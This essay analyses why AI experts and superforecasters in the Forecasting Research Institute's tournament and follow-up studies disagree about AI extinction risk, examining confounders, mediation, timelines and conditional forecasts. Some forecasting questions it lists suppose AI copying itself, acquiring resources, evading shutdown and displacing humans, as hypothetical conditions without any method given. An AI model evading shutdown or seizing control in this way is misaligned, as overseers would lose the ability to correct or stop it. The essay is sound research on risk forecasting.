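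Even a randomised trial guarantees only the first condition. The job-search trial randomised who attended a workshop but not who became more confident. Imai and colleagues estimated that confidence accounted for about a third of the small reduction in depression. They also calculated that an unmeasured factor linking confidence and depression with a correlation of about 0.2 would be enough to reduce that share to zero. The equivalent figure in an experiment on news coverage was 0.48. Nobody assigns people to careers in AI at random, so studies of AI experts have no guarantee of either condition and need this check even more.

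Membership of the effective altruism community is an obvious possible confounder, because members may hear arguments for early AGI and for high risk from the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 42% of the tournament's experts across all fields had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. It also found that 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters.

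A difference of this size in membership could produce a substantial gap by itself. Suppose that people who have attended a meetup give an average risk of 10%, that everyone else gives 1%, and that engagement with AI makes no difference. The experts' average would be 4.8% and the superforecasters' 1.8%, a gap of three percentage points. If the people who attend meetups also expect AGI sooner, a mediation analysis that left out membership would wrongly attribute some of the gap to timelines and the rest to engagement.

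The effect of membership is unknown, and attending one meetup is a weak sign of commitment. The natural check is to compare experts with superforecasters among people who have attended a meetup, or among people who have not. But only 9% of the superforecasters, seven or eight people, have attended one.

People might also join the community because of their work. For example, someone might take a job at an AI company, make friends with colleagues who go to meetups, and then change their mind about both timelines and risk. Membership would then be one of the ways engagement affects beliefs, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect under study. Imai and colleagues warn that researchers can't adjust for a confounder that the original cause has influenced, even a measured one, without making an additional assumption. A survey would therefore need to ask whether and when people joined.

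### Which came first

A mediator has to come after the cause and before the outcome, as Imai, Keele and Yamamoto point out. Surveys usually measure engagement, timelines and risk estimates at the same time, so they don't establish the order.

Some people take jobs at AI companies because they already expect AGI soon. In that case timelines are a confounder, which changes how to interpret the regression. In the earlier example, specialists' estimates are five percentage points higher than generalists' overall and two points higher among people with the same timeline. If becoming a specialist changes a person's timeline, it raises their estimate by five points, three of them through the timeline. If timelines instead lead people into the field, becoming a specialist raises the estimate by only two points, and the other three arise because people who expect AGI early worry more and are more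 likely to choose this work.

The data would look the same under both accounts, but if a typical superforecaster spent several years at an AI company, their estimate should rise by five points under one and two under the other. If experts and superforecasters had the same timelines, three of the five points between them would disappear whichever order is right, as long as timelines affect risk estimates. So even if timelines explain most of the gap, that would not show that technical experience changes anyone's mind about the danger.

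Concern about AI could also shorten people's timelines. A worried person may read more about rapid progress, seek out others who are worried, or take early dates more seriously because they would be so bad. Suppose that each standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary) of engagement raises concern by 0.5 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of concern shortens timelines by 0.6, and that timelines have no effect on concern. A regression would still show an indirect effect through timelines of about 0.15 out of a total of 0.5, which would wrongly suggest that timelines explain 30% of the difference.

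Researchers could follow the same people over several years, starting before they enter the field. They could then see whether people's timelines shortened after they entered or were short already, and whether changes in timelines tend to come before changes in risk estimates. Such a study wouldn't rule out a common cause, since a striking new model could change both. If the surveys were a year apart, it would also be hard to tell which belief changed first.

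### Imprecise timelines

If timelines are hard to measure, mediation analysis can find a direct effect that doesn't exist. Suppose engagement affects risk estimates only through timelines. One standard deviation of engagement brings timelines forward by 0.5 standard deviations, and bringing timelines forward by one standard deviation raises risk estimates by 0.6 standard deviations. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the direct effect is zero.

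Now suppose that survey answers measure people's real timelines with a reliability of 0.6, so that 60% of the variation in answers comes from real differences in belief and the rest from careless answers, ambiguous questions or changes of mood. Among people with the same engagement, the share is lower, about 53%, because engagement accounts for some of the real differences. The regression therefore puts the effect of timelines on risk estimates at 0.32 instead of 0.6, and the indirect effect comes out as 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. The total is still 0.30, so the remaining 0.14, nearly half, looks like a direct effect. A researcher could easily mistake it for the influence of technical knowledge.

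A larger sample would not solve this. *The trouble with triples*, which examines mediation in genetics, shows that when there is measurement error, data from any causal arrangement of three variables will be consistent with partial mediation. Analysts who ignore the error become more likely to find partial mediation as the sample grows, even when there is no indirect effect. An analysis of imprecise answers is therefore likely to find that timelines explain only part of the difference, even if they actually explain all or none of it.

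The reliability of answers to questions about AGI could well be as low as 0.6. The superforecasters gave very different timelines for "advanced AI" and for AGI, so a survey with only one of these questions would miss much of what they believed. Researchers could estimate the reliability and correct for it by asking about several milestones and repeating the questions a few weeks later.

Poor measures of engagement tend to cause the opposite error. If engagement has a direct effect and the label "AI expert" captures engagement only roughly, a person's timeline gives extra information about how engaged they are. The regression then attributes some of the direct effect to timelines. The two errors may partly cancel out, but a study that measures engagement and timelines with one crude question each can't show which error is larger.

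## Tournament forecasters asked to suppose that AGI arrives

After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed participants on how likely human extinction would be if AGI or TAI arrived by 2070. Participants also estimated how likely each was to arrive by then. The two sets of answers can be used to compare the groups under the same supposition and to calculate what each group's risk estimate would be with the other group's timelines.

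### How far apart the timelines were

Superforecasters gave a later date or a lower probability than AI experts did for every AI milestone, but the size of the difference varied widely. Hadshar reports these medians. "All experts" includes the AI experts and specialists in nuclear war, pathogens and other risks.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI (tournament) | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
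| Nick Bostrom affirms by 2050 that AGI exists (tournament) | 20.5% | 46% | 45.5% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms by 2100 that AGI exists (tournament) | 74.8% | 87% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 20% | 25% |
| TAI by 2070 (survey) | 3.8% | 15% | 16% |
| A year of more than 15% growth by 2100 (tournament) | 2.75% | 25% | 19% |
| A year of more than 15% growth by 2100 (survey) | 3% | 5% | 10% |

The groups nearly agreed that AGI would exist by the end of the century. They also gave fairly close dates for some specific abilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, while superforecasters expected this by 2050. In Karger's view, both groups expected fast progress and disagreed mainly about whether it would be dangerous and whether regulators would step in.

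Karger did find a large difference between the groups' forecasts of economic growth, and thought it pointed to a key mechanism behind their different risk estimates. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 25% chance of a year with more than 15% growth by 2100, nine times the superforecasters' figure. If AI became dangerous only after such a year, and both groups thought the danger was then equal, the difference in growth forecasts alone would explain the eightfold ratio between their extinction estimates. But only five AI experts answered the growth question in the tournament. When 23 AI experts answered it in the survey, their median was 5%, against 3% for superforecasters, which would explain a ratio of only 1.7.

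The table also gives a reason to doubt that working closely with AI shortens people's timelines. Experts from all fields combined had the same median date for advanced AI as the AI experts. In the survey, their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 25%, compared with 20% for the AI experts, so the median among experts outside AI must have been at least 25%. If experts of every kind had shorter timelines than superforecasters, the cause may be something they shared, such as their much greater involvement in effective altruism, though the samples are too small to settle this.

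### Why similar questions drew different answers

The superforecasters' 13% probability of AGI by 2070 is hard to reconcile with their median date for advanced AI. It is equally hard to reconcile with their forecasts about Bostrom, since a straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070.

This is partly because some milestones are harder to reach. An AI could pass the tournament's four tests for "advanced AI" without being able to replace most workers, and so fall short of the survey's AGI. TAI also requires the economy to respond quickly. Karger pointed out that people might adopt very capable AI gradually and under regulation, in which case output would never jump by 15% in a year.

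The form of the question also matters. Participants gave a date for advanced AI but a probability for AGI. Someone who doubts a milestone will ever be reached can easily express that with a low probability, but being asked "when" prompts them to name a year.

The survey gives direct evidence that wording changed people's answers. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can hardly explain such large differences.

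The people who gave dates were also not the same group as those in the survey. At most 34 superforecasters gave a date for advanced AI, so at least 44 of the 78 in the survey had not given one. Participants had to answer a random selection of the tournament's shorter-run questions and could answer more if they wished, so people interested in AI may have been more likely to give a date.

The tournament forecasters also had months of discussion and financial incentives, while the survey respondents answered alone and without pay between November 2022 and February 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the survey, on 30 November 2022. If the release had any effect, it should have shortened timelines, so it does not explain why the survey's timelines were longer.

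FRI also derived a timeline indirectly by putting some of the superforecasters' answers into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train TAI. The result was a roughly 35% chance by 2070, about nine times the 3.8% that superforecasters gave when asked directly. Hadshar cautions that the model has many other inputs, so this result does not represent the superforecasters' own view.

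The two groups' forecasts for AGI by 2070 were only seven percentage points apart, while superforecasters' own answers to similar questions differed by several times as much. The AI experts' timelines were not stable either. Over months of discussion in the tournament, the spread of their dates for advanced AI grew by 35%, while the spread among superforecasters shrank by 38%. There were only nine experts, however, so a single person could have caused the increase.

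### Risk estimates under the same supposition

The survey's conditional forecasts come from 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts. For comparison, Hadshar gives the tournament forecasts of the people who also answered the survey, including 21 of the AI experts. Their medians are somewhat lower than those for all participants, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The last two columns are calculated from Hadshar's figures.

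| Extinction risk | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no supposition | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| By 2100, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 |
| By 2200, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 | 2 |

When participants supposed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadrupled and the AI experts' tripled. Both rose because the two groups thought AGI by 2070 unlikely, so their ordinary estimates mostly reflected futures without it, in which they see less danger. The experts' estimate went from about nine times the superforecasters' to about six times, but the gap grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points because the experts started from a much higher figure.

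When the forecasters supposed that TAI arrives, the ratio narrowed further, to three, because the AI experts' estimate rose only from 2% to 3%. The experts thought TAI half as dangerous as AGI, which is odd because TAI is supposed to be the more demanding milestone. The survey defined TAI purely by growth in world output, so they may have taken a booming economy as a sign that people still had AI under control. Someone could also have imagined a boom that had little connection to dangerous AI.

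If AGI arrives by 2070, extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk but raises the AI experts' only from 6% to 7%. These figures imply that a world with AGI that survives to 2100 faces a risk of about 2% over the following century according to superforecasters, and about 1% according to AI experts. The AI experts seem to expect most of the danger within a few decades of AGI's arrival, while superforecasters expect it to be more spread out. Part of the ratio between the two groups' estimates for 2100 may therefore come from differing views of how long AGI would take to cause extinction after it arrives. Some participants may also have just added a little for the longer period without thinking much about the 22nd century.

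### Giving each group the other's timelines

FRI did not publish a calculation that swaps the groups' timelines. The following one is only an illustration, and treats each group's medians as the beliefs of one person. That person's overall estimate has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction | no AGI)

Here "AGI" means AGI by 2070, and extinction is by 2100. The survey provides everything except the risk without AGI, which follows from the other figures. For superforecasters:

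0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × P(extinction | no AGI)

This gives a risk of about 0.11% without AGI. For AI experts:

2% = 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × P(extinction | no AGI)

This gives 1%. The remaining risk could come from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100, or from less capable AI, for instance if it helped someone make a biological weapon.

If the superforecasters now adopt the AI experts' 20% chance of AGI and keep their other beliefs, their estimate becomes:

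0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11% ≈ 0.29%

If the AI experts adopt the superforecasters' 13%, theirs becomes:

0.13 × 6% + 0.87 × 1% = 1.65%

The superforecasters' estimate rises by about 0.06 percentage points, which closes 4% of the original gap. The AI experts' estimate falls by 0.35 points, which closes 20%. The shares differ because the AI experts think AGI adds five percentage points of risk, while superforecasters think it adds less than one. On a logarithmic scale, the two swaps close similar shares of the gap, 11% and 9%.

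In the same calculation with TAI, the gap shrinks by 5% if the superforecasters change their timelines and by 7% if the AI experts change theirs. The groups differ much more about when TAI will arrive, but they think its arrival makes less difference to the risk.

Even when superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate was 1%. That was half the 2% that AI experts gave without this assumption, although the experts thought AGI by 2070 was only 20% likely.

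### Problems with the data

A serious weakness of the conditional question is that it asked for the probability of "human extinction" if AGI arrived by 2070, without specifying that AI had to be the cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, and experts across all fields had put it at 6%. When supposing AGI in the survey, superforecasters also gave a median of 1%, and AI experts gave 6%. If participants took the question literally, the supposition may have changed their estimates very little.

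Many participants probably assumed that the question was about AI, and Hadshar presents the answers that way. If they included other causes, the swap exaggerates the effect of timelines. The superforecasters' separate estimates for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.09%, but their tournament estimate for all causes was about 0.6 percentage points above their estimate for AI. Subtracting either amount from the 1% leaves between 0.4% and 0.9% for AI. At 0.4%, giving superforecasters the AI experts' timelines would close only about 1% of the gap.

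Medians cause a different problem, because the forecaster with the median estimate for AGI may not have the median estimate for extinction. Timelines varied widely among superforecasters, and about a quarter of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070. If those forecasters also thought AGI especially dangerous, they would account for much of the group's average concern, and a calculation from medians would miss their contribution.

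The AI experts' medians are also imprecise. For a random sample of 23 people, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the seventh-lowest answer to the seventh-highest. Those answers could be far apart in a group that disagreed as much as the AI experts did. The sample was also not random, and the AI experts who skipped the survey seem to have been more worried than those who answered. The median tournament forecast was 3% among all the AI experts and 2% among those who answered the survey.

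The ordinary estimates come from the tournament and the conditional ones from the unpaid survey, so the increase between them may partly reflect the change of setting. The survey's medians for extinction are all whole percentages. A superforecaster who would have settled on 0.6% after long discussion might have written 1%. Collecting both estimates at the same time, with the same incentives, would have been better.

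The swap also depends on the survey's long timelines. If superforecasters gave AGI a 42% chance by 2070, as their forecasts on the Bostrom question suggest, a 1% risk in those cases would contribute 0.42% to their overall estimate, more than the 0.225% they gave. The AI experts' answers conflict in the same way. A rough calculation can still be made by assuming that all the risk comes from AGI that arrives by 2070. Linear interpolation between the AI experts' answers to the Bostrom question gives about a 62% chance by 2070. The overall estimates would then be about 0.4% for superforecasters and 3.7% for AI experts. Giving superforecasters the AI experts' timelines would close 6% of that gap, while the reverse would close 36%.

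### What "by 2070" leaves open

The question did not specify when AGI would arrive, so an AI expert might picture it in 2046 and a superforecaster in 2060, their groups' median dates for advanced AI. The AI expert would then be considering 54 years in which a catastrophe could happen before 2100, and the superforecaster 40.

If the risk is the same in each year after AGI arrives, moving the superforecasters' arrival date to 2046 would raise their conditional estimate from 1% to about 1.35%. The AI experts' conditional estimate would then be about 4.4 times as high as theirs, instead of 6 times. Superforecasters who adopted both this earlier date and the AI experts' 20% chance of AGI would close about 7% of the original gap, compared with 4% if they adopted only the 20% chance.

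The date of AGI's arrival could matter more to forecasters who strongly believe that preparation reduces the risk. For a 14-year difference to explain the whole sixfold ratio through preparation alone, the risk would have to halve about every five and a half years. Few people would accept what that rate implies about the risk from AGI in the 2020s, but a slower decline could still explain part of the ratio. The survey can't show how much, because FRI did not ask forecasters to suppose that AGI arrives in a particular decade.

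### A participant's higher estimate

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, thought beliefs about AI progress mattered much more than these calculations suggest. Participants still disagreed at the end about whether AI would have a big impact this century, and McCluskey guessed that about half of that disagreement came from "a large disagreement about how powerful AI will be this century".

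According to McCluskey, many superforecasters saw the latest advances as more hype in a field with a long history of disappointments. One of them thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality, but after McCluskey pointed them to Pearl's work, they could imagine the problem being solved. Doubts like these affect timelines, and longer or better-informed discussions might have removed more of them.

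But how powerful AI becomes depends on more than when AGI arrives. Two people could both suppose that AI will be able to do all human work by 2070, while one expects it to stay near human level and the other expects it to become vastly more capable within a year. They would probably give very different risk estimates, and none of that difference would count as an effect of timelines in the survey. McCluskey wanted the teams to concentrate on questions such as how suddenly AGI would go from human to superhuman ability and when unaligned AGI would become dangerous.

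McCluskey's guess is also one participant's impression of the debates, and it is about AI's impact in general. People can agree that AI will transform the economy and still disagree about whether it could kill everyone, so the estimate of one half may not apply to extinction. The guess does not contradict the low shares from the swap, but it suggests that asking about the arrival of superhuman AI might have brought the groups closer together than asking about AGI did.

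### Evidence from individual forecasts

If timelines affect risk estimates, people who expect AGI sooner should tend to give higher estimates of risk than others in the same group. FRI does not appear to have published a correlation between timelines and risk estimates for the tournament's participants.

The nearest published result is about short-run forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had compared the third of participants with the highest estimates of AI risk with the third with the lowest, and that the two groups' median forecasts on short-run questions were similar. Karger also thought that experts who disagreed about trends in the cost of training AI did not differ much on risk.

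This counts against the idea that worried people are simply those who expect faster progress in the next few years. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because people who agree about 2024 can still disagree about 2050. Karger and colleagues report in their peer-reviewed paper on the tournament that the participants most convinced of AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones.

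Karger also mentioned that participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others. A general belief that the world is fragile would explain this more easily than AI timelines would, and it would raise people's estimates of AI risk regardless of when they expected AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib* contains the tournament's individual forecasts, with an anonymous identifier for each participant. Anyone can therefore check part of this by matching participants' dates for advanced AI with their estimates of extinction risk. Repeating the swap person by person would also require answers from the follow-up survey, which the listed files do not include.

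The result would depend on whether the researcher measured risk in percentage points or on a logarithmic scale. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an outside analysis of the tournament data, covers 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. Among the nonzero forecasts, the lowest was about one in 100 billion, and 5% were below about one in a million. In percentage points, these tiny estimates are practically the same, so a correlation would depend mostly on the few people who gave high ones. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between one in a billion and one in a million would count as much as the difference between 0.1% and 100%, although few people can have had good reasons for choosing between such small numbers.

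The comparison would also include few people, since at most 34 superforecasters and nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI. With 43 people, a measured correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.55.

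## A structured debate between concerned experts and sceptical forecasters

Some people who read about the 2022 tournament suspected that the AI experts and superforecasters had not properly absorbed each other's arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the full account. The study also appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

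FRI chose 22 people for the debate. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. FRI found this group by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then searching more widely.

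The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also questioned AI risk specialists from organisations such as Google DeepMind.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. During the project, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the lowest estimate in the concerned group (2.4%) was still above the highest among the sceptics (2%).

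The debate contributed little even to this slight convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as that side would have put them, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

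Because FRI picked people who disagreed strongly, the final estimates differ by a factor of about 170, far more than the tournament's eightfold ratio for extinction. The study can help identify which other beliefs go with high and low estimates of risk, but it can't show how much a typical AI expert differs from a typical superforecaster, or whether working with AI causes the difference.

### Agreement about powerful AI

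The two groups gave almost the same median probability that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, at 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and a panel of economists would judge whether it had arrived.

If all the danger came when powerful AI arrived, timelines would explain none of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. Assuming that no catastrophe happens without powerful AI, dividing each group's final risk estimate by its probability of powerful AI gives the risk if powerful AI arrives, which is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics.

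Even if the two groups expected powerful AI at very different times within the century, the difference in years of exposure to the risk could hardly produce a gap this large. Suppose a concerned participant expects powerful AI in 2045 and thinks the 20% risk builds up evenly from then until 2100, at about 0.4% a year. A sceptic who agreed about the yearly risk but put the total at 0.12% would have to expect powerful AI less than four months before 2100.

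Extra time for preparation might explain more of the gap. If the sceptics expected powerful AI 30 years later than the concerned group, the risk would have to halve with about every four years of delay to account for the whole ratio. That is faster than the rate needed to explain the tournament's extinction gap, and even that slower rate implied implausibly high risks from AGI in the 2020s.

### Disagreement about explosive growth

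The groups disagreed much more about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, the usual test for transformative AI. The concerned group's median was 43%, with answers from 15% to 75%. The sceptics' median was 2%, and none of them gave a figure above 11.2%.

FRI asked participants how likely an existential catastrophe would be if explosive growth occurred, and used their other answers to calculate the probability if it did not. With explosive growth, the median was 26% for the concerned group and 0.50% for the sceptics. Without it, the medians were 19.75% and 0.10%. So even if everyone knew that explosive growth was coming, the concerned group's median estimate would be about 50 times the sceptics'.

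These figures allow the same kind of swap as the tournament's follow-up survey, again treating each group's medians as one person's beliefs. The overall estimates implied by the medians are:

Concerned: 0.43 × 26% + 0.57 × 19.75% ≈ 22.4%

Sceptics: 0.02 × 0.50% + 0.98 × 0.10% ≈ 0.11%

If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's 43% chance of growth, their estimate would rise to about 0.27%, two and a half times their original estimate. This would close less than 1% of the gap between the groups in percentage points. If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 2%, its estimate would fall to 19.9%, closing about 11% of the gap.

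The medians also don't show that participants disagreed about what explosive growth would mean for the risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some argued that an AI that could transform the economy could also do great harm. Others reasoned that people would have to learn to control AI systems before they could get that much useful work out of them. Six of the eleven concerned participants thought growth would lower the risk. If those six came to share the sceptics' doubts that explosive growth will happen, their risk estimates would go up and the gap between the two groups would widen.

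### The value of discrimination

FRI measured how much the answer to a question would bring two people's risk estimates closer together, and called this the question's "value of discrimination". It took one person from each group and calculated the gap there would be between their estimates if the answer were yes, and if it were no. It then averaged the two gaps, weighting them by a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes, and compared this expected disagreement with the present one. A positive value means that the pair should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative value means that they should expect to disagree more.

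Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with two imaginary forecasters. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They differ because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Finding out who was right about growth would end nearly all of their disagreement, so the question scores 99.3% of the maximum possible value. The two camps would look much like Alice and Bob if timelines fully explained their disagreement about extinction risk.

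Among the real participants, by contrast, the question about growth by 2070 had a median score of −5.34% of the maximum across all 121 possible pairs of a concerned participant and a sceptic. The negative score means that learning the answer would be expected to push their views slightly further apart.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A concerned participant puts the overall risk at 25%, gives growth a 43% chance, and thinks the risk would be 20% with growth, which implies about 29% without it. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% in either case and gives growth a 2% chance. The compromise between their growth forecasts is about 11%, so growth probably won't happen, and learning this would raise the concerned participant's estimate to 29% while leaving the sceptic's at 0.1%. The expected gap between them therefore grows from about 25 percentage points to nearly 28. FRI's calculation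 uses a logarithmic scale, but the logic is the same.

Explosive growth is a poor stand-in for timelines, however, because a catastrophe could prevent it. One concerned participant, whom the report calls Xander, took the supposition of explosive growth to mean that very powerful AI had arrived and had "not killed humanity within that year", and so lowered the estimate. On this reading, the futures without explosive growth include those in which AI arrives early and kills everyone before the economy can grow that fast. The concerned group's 19.75% is therefore not an estimate of how dangerous AI would be if it developed slowly.

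### What would alarm the sceptics

FRI also asked about 34 possible developments by 2030, using both a quick and a more careful version of the question for two of them. Some would be signs of extremely fast progress, and others that AI was dangerous. The table compares the growth question with four of these developments. The last two columns give the median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens.

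| Event | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth above 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.50% |
| Unasked, an AI writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI software, by 2030 | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month, by 2030 | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
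| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, by 2030 | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AIs kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, by 2030 | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |

When asked to suppose that an AI would improve AI software on its own initiative before 2030, the sceptics gave a median estimate of catastrophe of only 0.21%, against 30% for the concerned group. Such an AI would imply very short timelines, so a sceptic who accepted the supposition would have little reason to expect decades of preparation. This is stronger evidence against the timeline explanation than the growth question, because the supposition puts rapid progress in the same few years for everyone.

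The sceptics responded more strongly to evidence of dangerous behaviour. Their estimate rose about tenfold if evaluators found that AI could survive and spread on its own, though they thought this very unlikely. Answering this question would bring the two groups closer together than answering any other, but would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between the median pair. Most of that convergence would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if 2030 passed without such a finding.

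These answers are not very reliable. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of the questions and about an hour on a few. When the concerned group considered the deaths question quickly, its median risk if the event happened was 37%. When it spent longer on a similar version, the median was 17%, lower than its ordinary estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The sceptics' answers may also understate how much they would change their estimates if the event actually happened. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is nearly impossible by 2030 may imagine a case that only just meets the definition, while a concerned participant imagines something far more capable.

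*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a separate FRI project, found a similar pattern. The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters how each answer would affect their estimates. For comparison, they also used popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

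Each question received a score for how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction its answer would remove on average, where 100% would mean removing all of it. A question about AI matching human intelligence scored 0.14%, and one about AI passing a demanding version of the Turing test scored 0.27%. The highest score, 6.34%, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths and people failing to respond effectively. A question about AI systems freezing assets, blocking votes or restricting movement for a substantial part of a country's population scored 3.55%.

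The scores reflect how likely each event seems, so a milestone can score low because forecasters already feel sure whether it will happen. At least one measure of progress was informative, as a question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, scored 1.68%. Still, these superforecasters did not expect news about human-level AI to change their estimates of extinction risk much.

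McCaslin and colleagues also noticed that interviewees who seemed to expect faster progress tended to see more risk, although the interviewers did not ask for timelines directly. Both findings can be true, because people with short timelines may be more worried on average even if changing a sceptical superforecaster's timeline would have little effect on their risk estimate.

### A gap of 405 years

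The best evidence that timelines matter comes from another question, in which FRI asked when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". By then, AI would have at least as much power over people as people had over other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

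Participants also estimated the chance of several severe outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI (through misuse, deliberately or by accident), the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The medians for at least one of these happening were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
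| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each is a separate median. The two groups' estimates for the whole thousand years are close, but the concerned group puts nearly all of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics put most of it later. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks when people consider longer periods and a wider range of bad outcomes.

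Of those two changes, only the longer period relates to timelines. The concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Its estimate for any of the severe outcomes by 2100 was less than five times the sceptics'. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio further, to 1.3. Measured by ratios, most of the narrowing came from counting less extreme outcomes.

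In percentage points, the result is the opposite. The gap grew from about 20 points for existential catastrophe by 2100 to 27 points for the wider set of outcomes by the same date, then fell to 10 points over the thousand years, so all of the narrowing came from the longer period.

The wider set also includes harms that have little to do with AI taking power. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's 2%. This could account for about half of the sceptics' 7.6%. That part of their estimate may reflect worries about propaganda and surveillance rather than a belief that AI will cause extinction later than the concerned group expects.

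### Whether the displacement date is a timeline

The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but their median date for AI displacing humans was 350 years after that. They gave several reasons for the delay. AI might do most cognitive work and still fail at a "long tail" of important tasks, just as self-driving cars have struggled with rare situations. Robots might lag behind software, and training data might run out. These reasons all concern how fast AI's abilities will grow, so they are claims about timelines.

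Other reasons concerned what people would do with the technology. The sceptics gave a 20.4% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, because of cost, a collective decision or something else. Some sceptics also expected AI to remain a tool, or expected people and other AI systems to keep it under control. A sceptic with either expectation could predict extraordinary capabilities by 2050 and still answer "never" to the displacement question.

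The concerned group mainly fears that humans will lose control to AI systems that don't share human goals. A large part of that loss would be losing their position as the main force shaping the future. A forecast of when AI will displace humans from that position therefore already contains part of the judgement about risk, so using such forecasts to explain risk estimates is somewhat circular.

Displacement could happen without catastrophe, though. The concerned group's median date for displacement was 2045, but its median risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was only 20%, so its members must have thought humanity could well survive the change. Some participants said displacement need not be bad. The wording also leaves unclear whether displacement would include a future in which people gradually merge with AI, which some sceptics considered possible.

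An invented example shows how much the choice of milestone matters. Suppose a concerned forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will displace humans by 2100, a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance, and AI can't cause an existential catastrophe this century without displacing humans. If their overall estimates are 20% and 0.12%, the risk given displacement is 25% for the concerned forecaster and 2.4% for the sceptic. If the concerned forecaster adopted the sceptic's 5%, their overall estimate would fall to 1.25%, closing 94% of the gap. If the sceptic adopted the 80% instead, theirs would rise to 1.9%, closing only 9%.

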